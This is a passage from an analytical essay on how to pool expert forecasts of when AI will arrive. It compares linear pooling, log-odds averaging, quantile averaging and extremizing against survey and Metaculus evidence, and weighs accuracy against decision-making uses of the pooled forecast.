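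People who round more coarsely could also write 0% when they mean 3% or 4%. The medians of 10%, 30% and 50% suggest that respondents favored multiples of ten, but the table also includes answers of 2% and 4%, so some respondents were more precise.

#### Overconfidence

Adamczewski found that FAOL forecasts for 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The forecasters in one of these clusters will have been nearly certain of the wrong answer. Since nobody knows which cluster, this is a good reason to move the extreme forecasts at both ends toward the middle.

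Deciding how far to move forecasts of 0% and 100% toward the middle would require a record of how often things happen after researchers in this group call them impossible. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that their answers differ too much for most to be close to the truth, though the average of many noisy answers may still be fairly accurate.

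#### Belief

Some forecasts of 0% may be sincere. A researcher in 2023 could reasonably have thought that full automation of every occupation within 10 years had a negligible chance and that anyone who said 10% was mistaken. A person who thinks machines will never manage certain jobs would also answer 0% for every date. Raising these answers to 10% would replace a considered view with a number the respondent rejects.

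Comparing the two questions makes it harder to defend the zeros as settled beliefs. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should hold similar views. For the 20-year horizon, about 85% of those asked about tasks gave HLMI a probability of at least 4%, but half of those asked about occupations gave FAOL 2% or less.

If everyone had answered both questions as these groups did, at least 35% would have given HLMI 4% or more and FAOL 2% or less. Those answers are hard to reconcile, because machines that can do every task can do every job. The odds implied by the middle answers, 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, differ by a factor of 21.

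Part of the gap may have reasonable causes. Only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who answered about FAOL had just given dates for four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest job to automate could make anyone more cautious. But if a few preceding questions can change a researcher's odds by a factor of 20, an answer of 0% is poor evidence that the researcher has grounds for odds of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Adamczewski mentions the more radical possibility that expert opinion on these questions is undefined or unstable, in which case researchers have no settled number that better questions could elicit.

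### What to do with the zeros

On this evidence, an analyst shouldn't take the AI Impacts zeros literally. Some are probably rounded, and the wording of the question changed many people's answers so much that the exact value of a very small answer means little. But the survey doesn't show what number should replace the zeros, which is a good reason to avoid any method that depends on the replacement.

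Taking forecasts of 0% and 100% at face value hardly affects the linear pool. If 15% of a panel answered 0% and the right figure for all of them was 5%, correcting their answers would raise the pooled probability by 0.75 percentage points and usually wouldn't change the median.

Extreme answers can still affect a linear pool where the tail is thin. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, at least a quarter of the respondents' curves had reached about 100% by 2103. If those people should have said 90%, a linear pool's probability of later arrival would rise by at least 2.5 points. That increase is minor when the pool already gives later dates more than a third of the probability, but it would nearly double a tail of 3%.

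Winsorizing is unnecessary for a small panel of practised forecasters who avoid the extremes. Atkinson took the geometric mean of odds of the curves fitted to Samotsvety's forecasts without winsorizing, and the pooled forecast left 41% of the probability after 2050.

An analyst who wanted to average log-odds in a large survey could ask for answers in the form "1 in X", which might distinguish someone who means 1 in 300 from someone who means 1 in 300 million. Asking this way could also change people's answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues on the risk of extinction from AI. College graduates who saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave probabilities nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. If that happened with AI timelines, the format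 of the question would change a log-odds pool far more than any disagreement among the respondents.

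## Which method has been more accurate, and does that hold for distant dates?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AI arriving after 2050, so researchers have compared pooling methods on questions with known answers. On short-range yes-or-no questions, averaging log-odds has usually been slightly more accurate than averaging probabilities. But when forecasters each give a whole distribution for a quantity, such as the date of AI's arrival, averaging probabilities has the better record in the tails. The evidence on averaging dates conflicts.

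### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both, but the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If AI arrives after 2050, a forecaster who gave that a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.980 and a log score of 4.6, while one who gave it a 0.1% chance gets 0.998 and 6.9.

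The best pooling method depends on the score. In panel A, A2 and A4 give late arrival probabilities of 10% and 40%. An analyst who picked one of these forecasts at random would expect a Brier score of 0.585 if AI arrives late and 0.085 if it doesn't. The linear pool, 25%, improves on this by 0.0225 in either case, which is the largest improvement any forecast can guarantee. Under the log score, the geometric mean of odds, 21.4%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement, 0.067 in either case.

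In practice, log-odds averaging has scored better under the Brier score as well as under the log score, which might seem to favour it from the start.

### Short-range yes-or-no questions

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) pooled the forecasts of more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. The extremized average of the log-odds beat several widely used methods. According to the online essay *Aggregating forecasts*, these included the mean, the median and the beta-transformed linear pool, and the comparison used the Brier score. Averaging the log-odds without extremizing did less well but still beat the mean and the median.

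The essay also notes that the extremizing factor was fitted to the data at hand, so part of its lead may come from hindsight. Satopää and colleagues say a formula with a single adjustable number resists overfitting. Plain log-odds averaging has a smaller lead, but that finding is safer because the method has no number to adjust.

#### The Metaculus tests

Metaculus provides many more questions. In 2021 an analyst took 847 of its resolved yes-or-no questions and pooled the users' forecasts in several ways. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The table gives the average scores with and without the site's practice of giving newer forecasts more weight.

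| Method | Log score, newer forecasts weighted more | Log score, equal weights | Brier score, newer forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.370 | 0.409 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.380 | 0.417 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.386 | 0.430 | 0.115 |
| Linear pool | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.122 |

When newer forecasts were weighted more, log-odds averaging beat the linear pool by 0.022 in log score, equivalent to giving 69.1% rather than 67.6% to what actually happened. The weighting made about twice as much difference as the pooling method, and a linear pool with it did better than log-odds averaging without it. Someone pooling AI timelines may gain more by dropping old forecasts than by changing the averaging method.

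Extremizing by 2.5 gave the best Brier score in the table but a worse log score than the plain version or the median. It probably made many forecasts slightly better and a few confident mistakes much worse, and the log score penalizes those mistakes heavily.

A second researcher then tried a factor of 1.5 on recent questions, and it beat all the other methods. The first analyst was unimpressed, because some factor will always look good in hindsight unless the crowd was perfectly calibrated. By Metaculus's own measure, the crowd's underconfidence had fallen from 22% before 2020 to 4% since then, so an analyst adjusting future forecasts would have little to correct.

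A fairer test is to choose the extremizing factor using only the previous 100 resolved questions, then apply it to later ones. The second researcher gave such a factor about a 70% chance of beating plain log-odds averaging over the next 100 questions. The first analyst then ran the test on past questions and found extremizing only marginally ahead over the latest 200 or so, which the analyst thought too little to support the 70% estimate. Nobody can run this test for arrival after 2050, because there are no previous resolved questions to fit a factor to.

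#### Is it only the extremeness?

Log-odds averaging usually gives a more extreme forecast than the linear pool. If a crowd is underconfident, any method that moves its forecasts closer to 0 or 1 will score better, whether or not log-odds are the right scale. *Average probabilities, not log odds* offers this as an explanation for the whole result.

The second researcher's later figures, from 899 Metaculus questions, make it possible to check this. They include the extremizing factor that worked best in hindsight for each of the two averages.

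| Average | Log score, not extremized | Log score, best factor |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.370 | 0.350 (factor 1.55) |
| Probabilities | 0.392 | 0.355 (factor 1.60) |

Log-odds averaging's advantage shrinks by more than three-quarters, from 0.022 to 0.005, once the linear pool can be extremized too. Most of the advantage therefore depended on the crowd being underconfident. The remaining gap is small and might not appear on another set of questions.

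*Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978) reports a much older experiment in which people were overconfident instead. Seaver recruited eleven groups of four people, mostly graduate students, and ten of the groups took part in each session. In one session, each person answered 100 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and gave a probability that each chosen answer was right.

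Seaver used a version of the quadratic score on which higher is better and a person who always says 50% gets 0.5. Individuals averaged 0.494, slightly worse than if they had always said 50%. The linear pool scored 0.562 and the geometric mean of odds 0.570. After the groups had exchanged views, the linear pool did better, with 0.577 against 0.557 for the geometric mean of odds.

We would expect the two methods to differ little on questions like these. If four people say 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the linear pool is 65.0% and the geometric mean of odds is 65.9%. The results differ noticeably only when somebody gives a much more extreme answer than the others, as A1 and B1 do for distant dates.

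Multiplying the four people's odds together, which extremizes their average log-odds by a factor of 4, scored only 0.495 and lost nearly all the benefit of pooling. Seaver also tried factors from 1 to 10, and the best was 1, which means no extremizing. The factor that helped a crowd of more than a thousand geopolitical forecasters would have hurt these small groups. An analyst therefore needs to know which kind of panel the AI forecasters resemble.

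### Forecasts of quantities

An arrival date is a quantity, and tests on quantities cover the whole distribution, including the tails. Seaver ran a second session in which people gave probability curves for unknown percentages. If the curves are well calibrated, the true value falls in the outer 2% (below the 1% point or above the 99% point) on 2% of questions and in the middle half on 50%.

| Forecast | True values in the outer 2% | True values in the middle half |
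|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 25.1% | 28.7% |
| Density log pool | 23.7% | 29.8% |
| Linear pool | 5.0% | 52.4% |
| Linear pool after the groups exchanged views | 16.1% | 34.4% |

The individuals' curves were far too narrow, and the density log pool did almost nothing to correct this. The linear pool came close to the right width because it added the disagreement between people to the uncertainty each person stated. None of these forecasts was impressive, though, and the linear pool scored only slightly better overall than someone who considered every percentage equally likely.

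Discussion made the linear pool worse. People moved towards one another's answers without becoming much more accurate, so the pool lost much of the spread that had been making up for their overconfidence. The same could happen with teams such as Samotsvety, whose members discuss a question before they forecast, because their agreement narrows a linear pool whether or not they learned anything from the discussion.

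Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalysed two earlier sets of interval estimates using four simple pooling rules, including averages and medians. They found that pooling can reduce the overconfidence typical of individuals.

#### Does averaging dates work?

The best evidence for averaging dates comes from economics. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* uses growth and inflation forecasts from the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles, which for arrival forecasts means averaging dates, beat averaging probabilities both when the averaged probabilities were overconfident and when they were underconfident. The overconfident case is surprising because averaging quantiles always gives the narrower distribution, and an overconfident forecast is already too narrow. The narrower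 distribution can still be more accurate if its shape fits the outcomes better.

Cooke found nearly the opposite in 49 expert studies conducted since 2006. The studies asked 530 experts about subjects from volcanic eruptions to ice sheets. In each study, the experts answered the questions of interest and also, usually, 10 or more test questions from their own field to which the analysts knew the answers.

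For each study, Cooke calculated the chance that the true values would fit the pooled probabilities as poorly as they did if those probabilities were right. The test rejects a pool as inaccurate when that chance is below 5%. About 2.5 of 49 perfectly calibrated pools should fail by chance.

| Method | Fails at the 5% level | Fails at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2 | 1 |
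| Linear pool, weighted by performance | 3 | 1 |
| Average of quantiles | 28 | 15 |

Failing at the 0.1% level means that a result this bad would occur in fewer than one in a thousand studies if the pool's probabilities were accurate. Quantile averaging failed this often because it produced narrow distributions from overconfident experts. Only 140 of the 530 experts passed the same test individually. The narrower distributions did earn quantile averaging about twice the linear pool's score on Cooke's measure of informativeness. But when Cooke combined accuracy and informativeness, quantile averaging was the best method in only four of the 49 studies.

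Averaging the experts' medians also gave worse single best guesses. The typical error was 63% of the true value, compared with 43% for the median of the linear pool. A few very large errors raised the average error to about 1,470 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for the linear pool. The average of AI Impacts respondents' dates for full automation has the same weakness, running to hundreds of thousands of years.

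Forecasters probably disagree more in the expert studies than in the economic forecasts. Professional economists predict a few familiar numbers from the same published data, so their distributions usually overlap. Some of the experts in Cooke's studies gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap, and the width of a quantile average doesn't depend on the distance between them. AI timelines are more like the expert studies, because experts who read the same report can still differ by decades, as Samotsvety's did.

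Quantile averaging doesn't always fail when experts' ranges don't overlap. Two of the studies, one on oil and one on the effect of IQ on earnings, had non-overlapping ranges and experts who were about equally confident. The linear pool passed in both. Quantile averaging passed easily in the IQ study but failed in the oil study, where the chance of a result as bad as the real one was about 2 in 10 billion. Its results differed because of where the true values fell, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the forecasts.

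The best-performing method was a linear pool that gives more weight to experts who did well on the questions with known answers. It had the highest combined score in 40 of the 49 studies, although Cooke set the weights and measured the results on the same questions. An analyst of AI timelines could copy this by asking each forecaster for distributions over next year's benchmark scores or computing costs, which would identify people whose ranges are too narrow. Applying those weights to forecasts about 2060 would assume that the same people are also too confident about that date.

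### From a few months to several decades

None of these tests involves dates decades away. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), which studies forecasts of the same kind as Satopää and colleagues', covers 166 geopolitical events that all fell between September 2011 and May 2013. Metaculus was about six years old when the tests on its data were done, so no resolved question could have been open much longer than that.

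The Metaculus users became better calibrated as the site aged, possibly because they could see which of their forecasts had been wrong. Someone who forecasts arrival after 2050 won't get that feedback for at least 24 years. Their confidence could be too low, like the early Metaculus crowd's, or too high, like that of most of Cooke's experts, and the two errors need opposite corrections.

The yes-or-no tests also provide little evidence about very small probabilities. The Metaculus analysis used a scale from 1% to 99%, which in effect winsorized every forecast at 1%. The good record of log-odds averaging therefore comes from tests without the inputs it handles worst, such as B1's 0.06% for arrival after 2100 or the zeros that made it fail on the AI Impacts survey.

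#### One outcome can't rank the methods

Even when 2050 has passed, the result will be very weak evidence of which method was best. The table gives the log score each pool of panel A would get.

| Pool | Post-2050 probability | Log score if AI arrives by 2050 | Log score if it arrives later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 32.6% | 0.39 | 1.12 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25.9% | 0.30 | 1.35 |
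| Median | 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.5 | 17.1% | 0.19 | 1.77 |

The four methods' accuracy ranking if AI arrives late would be the exact reverse of their ranking if it arrives early. The top method would rank first simply because its forecast leaned furthest towards what happened.

Many questions are needed to tell which method is more accurate. Suppose the geometric mean of odds is exactly right every time, and panels always split as panel A does. Its average lead over the linear pool would be about 0.011, but its lead on any single question would vary with a standard deviation of 0.14. The average lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 700 independent questions. AI milestones could not provide that many independent questions, because the same advances in computing and algorithms would bring many of the milestones forward together.

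Analysts can check the early part of a published timeline sooner than the tail, but methods that give similar early forecasts can still differ widely in the tail. For panel B, the linear pool gives a 64% chance that AI will not have arrived by the end of 2036, and averaging log-odds date by date gives 70%, so the two methods will get similar scores whatever happens by then. Their probabilities for arrival after 2100 are 23.9% and 2.3%, respectively.

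#### Which evidence fits AI timelines best

The yes-or-no results have larger samples, but the tests on quantities are closer to the problem of pooling arrival distributions because they examine the tails directly and use small panels of specialists who disagree strongly. On that evidence, the linear pool is the safest choice for a late tail. Date averaging has a good record only where the forecasts were probably already close together, and the density log pool left Seaver's overconfident groups nearly as overconfident as before.

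This preference is weak because those experts estimated quantities that already had true values or soon would, and their overconfidence may not carry over to people asked about the second half of the century. If AI forecasters are underconfident, the linear pool will make their tails too fat.

### Errors that everyone shares

All these methods can reduce errors that differ between forecasters, but they can't remove an error that the whole panel shares. Suppose every member of panel A has underestimated the odds of late arrival by a factor of 3. Correcting their forecasts raises the linear pool from 32.6% to 47.9%, the geometric mean of odds from 25.9% to 51.1% and the median from 20% to 42.9%. Each pool moves by at least 15 percentage points, more than the largest gap between any two of them before the correction.

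Metaculus users shared a small error of this kind, tending to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve "yes". In the test on 847 questions, the best of the simple methods was the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities without rescaling, with a score of 0.368. This method is incoherent because its answer depends on the wording of the question. For panel A, it puts the chance of late arrival at 18.5% if the question is whether AI arrives after 2050, and at 47.0% if the question is whether AI arrives by then. It did well on Metaculus because it always lowers the probability of "yes", which happened to be the right direction for that crowd.

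AI experts may share a larger error. AI Impacts' pooled 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2047 in its 2023 survey. If the 2023 answers were closer to the truth, most of the 2022 respondents gave dates that were too late, and averaging their answers differently would not have revealed the error. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark performance suggests that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

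Fast progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that the panel's dates for AGI are too late, because the Institute's definition of AGI covers whole occupations, and benchmarks may be easier to master than jobs. But if the experts underestimate the pace of progress on both, they put too much probability on distant dates under every pooling method.

Extremizing would make that error worse, since a factor of 1.5 raises the Institute's probability of arrival after 2050 from 60% to 65%. If the experts' odds of late arrival are twice what they should be, the right figure is 43%. To correct for this, an analyst has to shift the forecasts earlier using outside evidence, such as how the panel's past predictions about AI turned out, and then decide how to average them.

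## Should the pool be accurate or serve a decision?

Accuracy tests score a pooled forecast by how close it came to what happened, regardless of its use. Toby Ord has argued that the right average depends on that use. He often prefers to average probabilities when the result will go into an expected-value calculation, and he worries that a method with good Brier or log scores could lead to bad decisions there.

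### One pair of estimates, several averages

Suppose someone can take 10 for certain or gamble on a prize worth 500. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of winning, and another gives it 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, more than the certain 10. Averaging the log-odds gives about 1%, which makes it worth only about 5. Ord thinks the gamble is the better choice. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the 50% chance that the optimist is right is enough to make the gamble worth 25.

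Ord then lowers the second estimate to 0.0000001%. The average probability barely changes, but the pooled log-odds fall so far that the gamble would be worth less than the certain 10 even if the prize were 1,000 times larger. If the second expert said exactly zero, no prize would be large enough to justify the gamble, which Ord finds "crazy".

One objection is that competent forecasters would almost never disagree so much unless one of them had nearly conclusive evidence. Ord replied that scientific experts often calculate an answer like 10^-12 and report it as their probability, without allowing for mistakes in the model.

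If the same two figures are an institution's yearly chances of failing, and someone wants to know how long the institution will last, a different average is better.

| What the analyst averages | Yearly failure rate | Expected lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 5.05% | 19.8 years |
| Log-odds | about 1% | about 100 years |
| Lifespans (10 and 1,000 years) | 0.198% | 505 years |

Ord prefers an expected lifespan of 100 years to one of 19.8, and prefers 505 to both. This doesn't count against averaging probabilities, because the 19.8 comes from averaging the two yearly rates and then assuming the result stays constant, whereas a linear pool's rate falls over time, as panel B's did. Linearly pooling the experts' whole survival curves, rather than their yearly rates, gives both of Ord's preferred answers: a 5.05% chance of failure in the first year and an expected lifespan of 505 years.

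The same applies to the expected wait for AI. The two forecasters in Panel B give yearly arrival rates of 10% and 1%. A constant rate equal to the average of these implies an expected wait of 18 years, and a constant rate equal to their geometric mean implies 32 years. Averaging the forecasters' expected waits gives 55 years, which is also the mean of their linear pool. A funder whose project earns a fixed amount every year until AI arrives would want the 55-year figure.

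That figure becomes infinite if anyone gives "never" a positive probability. But real projects don't last forever. If this one can run for at most 100 years, B1 expects it to run for 10 years and B2 for 63, an average of 36.6. Someone certain that AI will never arrive would answer 100 years.

### Why expected value favours the linear pool

Suppose a project costs c and pays V if AI arrives after 2050 or never, and nothing otherwise. Forecaster i gives late arrival a probability p_i, so by that forecast the project is worth Vp_i − c. With weights w_i that add up to 1, the average of these values is

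w_1(Vp_1 − c) + … + w_n(Vp_n − c) = V(w_1p_1 + … + w_np_n) − c

The expression in the last bracket is the linear pool, so averaging the forecasters' expected values gives the same answer as pooling their probabilities linearly and then calculating one expected value. No other pool gives the same answer for every set of forecasts.

Suppose a project costs 25 and pays 100 if AI arrives late. It is worth funding only if the probability of late arrival is above 25%. Some of Panel A's pools put that probability above 25%, and others put it below.

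| Pool | Post-2050 probability | Expected gain after cost | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 32.6% | +7.6 | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25.9% | +0.9 | Yes |
| Median | 20% | −5.0 | No |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.5 | 17.1% | −7.9 | No |

The five forecasters would calculate gains of −22, −15, −5, +15 and +65, which average +7.6. Three of them would refuse the project, so a funder using the median would refuse it too. A funder using the linear pool would accept it only because A5's expected gain is so large.

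Averaging log-odds makes the decision depend on A1's forecast as well. If that forecast were 2% instead of 3%, the pooled probability would fall to 24.3% and the project would no longer be worth funding. The same change would lower the linear pool by only 0.2 percentage points. All four methods would lead to the same decision if the project cost 15 or 35, so the choice of method matters only when the cost is close to the expected payoff.

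*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool on similar grounds. In its example, one expert gives an event a probability of either 1% or 3%, and another gives either 0.01% or 0.0000001%. The essay argues that a decision-maker should care more about whether the first expert says 1% or 3%, because for an important event, nearly all of the expected value comes from the chance that the higher estimate is right. The average of the log-odds, however, changes far more with the second expert's answer.

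There is also a theoretical argument for linear pooling, based on decisions that everyone supports. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Gilboa and colleagues, in which a restricted version of the rule "respect unanimous preferences" leads to linear averaging of beliefs. The paper extends this result to groups that follow such a rule only approximately. Other pools can lead to rejecting a bet that every member would accept. For example, every member of panel A expects a return of at least 85 from a bet that costs 84 and pays 100 unless AI arrives between 2051 and 2100. But averaging log-odds along the cumulative curve gives that period a 16.5% probability, higher than any member does, so the expected return is only 83.5, less than the bet costs. Under the linear pool, the expected return is 90.5.

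### When the payoffs differ

The equality fails if an analyst averages the probabilities and the payoffs separately when forecasters disagree about both. Suppose A5 expects AI to be late because of a long economic collapse, and thinks the project's payoff would be only 20 in that case, while the others still expect 100. The five forecasters' expected payoffs before costs are then 3, 10, 20, 40 and 18, which average 18.2, so a project costing 25 isn't worth funding. But multiplying the average payoff of 84 by the average probability of 32.6% gives 27.4, which would wrongly support funding it. The product is too high because A5, who is the most confident that the project will have time to work, also expects the lowest payoff.

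Payoffs that depend on the arrival date can cause the same error even if everyone agrees on them. Suppose the project pays 100 if AI arrives between 2051 and 2100, and 200 if it arrives later or never. Panel A's expected payoffs are then 3.5, 12, 28, 65 and 170, an average of 55.7. An analyst who has only the post-2050 probabilities needs an average payoff for late arrival. Given late arrival, the forecasters' expected payoffs range from 117 to 189, with a mean of about 146. Multiplying 146 by 32.6% gives only 47.5, because this calculation doesn't account for A5 giving late arrival the highest probability and placing most of that probability after 2100.

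Keeping the dates separate fixes this. The linear pool gives 9.5% to 2051–2100 and 23.1% to later dates, so the expected payoff is 9.5 + 46.2 = 55.7. More generally, if v(t) is an agreed payoff for arrival at date t, the average of the forecasters' expected payoffs equals the expected payoff under the linear pool of their whole distributions.

### The case for pooling beliefs first

Jaime Sevilla, who recommends averaging log-odds by default, thinks an analyst should pool beliefs first and work out the consequences afterwards. In his view, the ideal pooled forecast is the probability of the event given everything the forecasts reveal, and that probability doesn't depend on what someone plans to do with it. A good reason to treat late arrival as more likely when funding a project is an equally good reason to do so in a published timeline.

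He also argues that calculating expected values before pooling throws away information. Suppose one forecaster's arrival dates follow a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and another's are centred on 2080 with a standard deviation of 20. The average of the two expected dates is 2060. The density log pool, which gives more influence to the narrower curve, is centred on 2042, and that date can't be calculated from the two expected dates alone. Linear pooling gives the same mean in either order, but Sevilla regards this as a happy coincidence that doesn't carry over to cases where another pool is right.

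Forecasters can also agree on a decision and all be wrong. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and another gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. For AI timelines, the outcomes could be arrival by 2050, arrival between 2051 and 2100, and anything later. One expert seems to have strong evidence against the earliest period, and the other against the middle one. Logarithmic pooling gives the last outcome 94.6%, which is sensible if both experts are calibrated. At that probability, a project that costs 60 and pays 100 only if the last outcome occurs would be well worth funding. Both experts would refuse it, as would anyone using the linear pool, because they would put the chance of the payoff at 49.98%.

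Ord gives an even simpler example. A, B and C are each dealt one card at random from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. After looking at their own cards, A and B each privately report a 50% chance that C will win. Anyone holding the king would have reported 0%, so C must have it and is certain to win, yet any average of their reports is 50%. The example shows that the right pool depends on how the forecasters got their numbers, which supports Sevilla's approach as much as Ord's. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) takes the similar position that the correct formula depends on what the reported numbers mean and how their sources are related.

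Much of the disagreement disappears once the assumptions are explicit. Ord says he usually imagines that one of the estimates is the true probability and that nobody knows which. If so, the linear pool is the right belief, and pooling first leads to the same decisions as averaging expected values. If the forecasters are all reading the same evidence or each have a different part of it, there is no special reason to use the average of their expected values. The decision determines which errors matter most, but whether the forecasters are rival models depends on the evidence.

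A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* avoids that question by suggesting that analysts average on whatever scale they care about, such as probabilities for a bet or years for a lifespan, and then convert back. But an analyst who applied this to the institution would use a 5.05% failure rate for one purpose and 0.198% for another. Both can be true only if the rate falls over time, so it is safer to pool the whole curve and calculate both answers from it.

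### Scores are also decisions

The choice between accuracy and usefulness is not a sharp one, because every measure of accuracy penalizes some errors more than others. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) match each scoring rule to its own pooling method in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*.

On a yes-or-no question, let g(p) be the difference between the reward for forecasting p if the event happens and the reward if it doesn't. Treating a lower penalty as a higher reward, the two usual scores give

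- Brier score: g(p) = p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1
- Log score: g(p) = ln p − ln(1 − p), which is the log-odds

The matching pool is the forecast whose g equals the weighted average of the experts' g values. This means averaging probabilities for the Brier score and log-odds for the log score.

If an analyst earns a reward for the pooled forecast and pays each expert a weighted share of what that expert's own forecast would have earned, the matching pool gives the analyst the same profit whatever happens. Any other forecast would earn less in at least one outcome, so the matching pool has the highest guaranteed profit. Equivalently, it guarantees the largest improvement over picking an expert at random.

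The table shows this for experts who say 10% and 50%. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert, on average | 0.530 | 0.130 | 1.498 | 0.399 |
| 30% (linear pool) | 0.490 | 0.090 | 1.204 | 0.357 |
| 25% (geometric mean of odds) | 0.563 | 0.063 | 1.386 | 0.288 |

Compared with picking an expert at random, the linear pool improves the Brier score by 0.040 whether or not the event happens, and the geometric mean of odds improves the log score by about 0.111 either way. If the scores are swapped, the change depends on the outcome. The 25% forecast from the geometric mean of odds has a worse Brier score than a random expert if the event happens.

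Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of score as a value judgement. Someone who uses the log score treats 1% and 0.1% as very different, while someone who uses the Brier score treats them as nearly the same. They suggest using the same judgement to choose how to pool forecasts. Their guarantee is only about beating a randomly chosen expert, so following this suggestion doesn't make the linear pool more accurate under the Brier score.

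The Brier score is directly linked to funding losses when many projects each pay 1 if AI is late and their costs c are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A funder who gives late AI a probability of p funds every project that costs less than p. If AI is late, the funder misses a gain of 1 − c on each project that cost more than p, for a total of (1 − p)²/2. If AI is early, the funder loses c on each project that cost less than p, for a total of p²/2. Each total is half the Brier score for that outcome.

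Weighting each project by 1/[c(1 − c)] instead produces the log score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves both results in general. A project worth funding at a 1% chance of success gets about 25 times as much weight as one worth funding only at 50% or more. The log score therefore suits a funder with many cheap long shots, for whom the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a lot.

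A funder with one project only needs the pool to be on the right side of one threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* shows that different pools can lead to the same decision when the threshold is 50%. For instance, with two equally weighted forecasts, the linear pool is above 50% exactly when the geometric mean of odds is. Panel A's project has a threshold of 25%, and these two pools can fall on opposite sides of it.

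### Keeping the whole set of forecasts

Ord concludes that no single average serves every purpose, so a decision-maker should keep the whole set of forecasts and calculate with all of them. He admits that this is too general to give much guidance without further work. For late arrival, it could mean recording each forecaster's full distribution, their probability of "never" and what they think the project would achieve in each case. The funder would then calculate the project's value separately for each forecaster and average the results. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) describes a similar decision-maker, who keeps a set of probability distributions and takes a linear combination of the utilities they imply.

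If everyone agrees on the payoffs and the weights are the same, this gives the same decision as the linear pool. The extra detail is useful when the funder could learn more before paying. Suppose one of panel A's five members is right, and each is equally likely to be. Funding the project now has an expected gain of 7.6. A funder who could first find out who was right would fund the project only if it was A4 or A5, for an expected gain of (15 + 65)/5 = 16. Finding out is therefore worth up to 16 − 7.6 = 8.4. If all five had said 32.6%, the pool would be the same, but finding out who was right would be worth nothing.

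Sevilla accepts this use of the spread. He thinks the spread matters when more information is available, and that otherwise a single best guess is enough.

Keeping the forecasts separate is also risky because it draws attention to the worst case. Suppose the project cost 40. Refusing it would forgo a gain of 50 if A5 is right, and funding it would lose 37 if A1 is right. Someone minimizing their largest possible regret would fund it, even though it loses 7.4 on average. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview, lists minimizing regret instead of maximizing impact as a common mistake in planning for AI, along with using point estimates and discarding their error bars.

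In the Forethought essay, Ord uses Kokotajlo's distribution to show what is lost by relying on a single number. It gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord wants funders to think about their whole portfolio, hedging against early arrival while backing slower work that would be useful if AI comes late. He recommended the same to governments in his interview with Rob Wiblin, including treaties and new institutions among the slower projects.

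A reply to the Forethought essay accepts broad distributions but argues that most people should still focus on early arrival. It argues that work has more leverage if AI comes soon, partly because the world will have changed less and the danger is greater. It adds that work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI is late, more so than work aimed at late arrival does if AI is early. Better pooling can't establish how the benefits of work vary with the arrival date, but the pool does determine how large the difference must be to justify favoring one case. For panel A, compare a fast project that brings benefits only if AI arrives by 2050 with an equally expensive slow one that brings benefits only if it doesn't. With the linear pool, the slow project is the better choice if its benefits would be more than 2.1 times the fast one's. The required ratio is 2.9 with the geometric mean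 of odds, 4 with the median, and 4.9 with the extremized pool.

Funders can do these calculations only if someone publishes the individual forecasts, as Samotsvety did in January 2023. All eight of its forecasters put the post-2050 probability at 25% or more, so none would clearly reject the project that costs 25 and pays 100. But a funder should leave out the 10% to 20% that F1 and F6 each gave to catastrophes that prevent AI. F1's expected payoff then falls to between 5 and 15, below the project's cost, while the average for all eight falls from 37.5 to between 32.5 and 35, still enough to fund the project.
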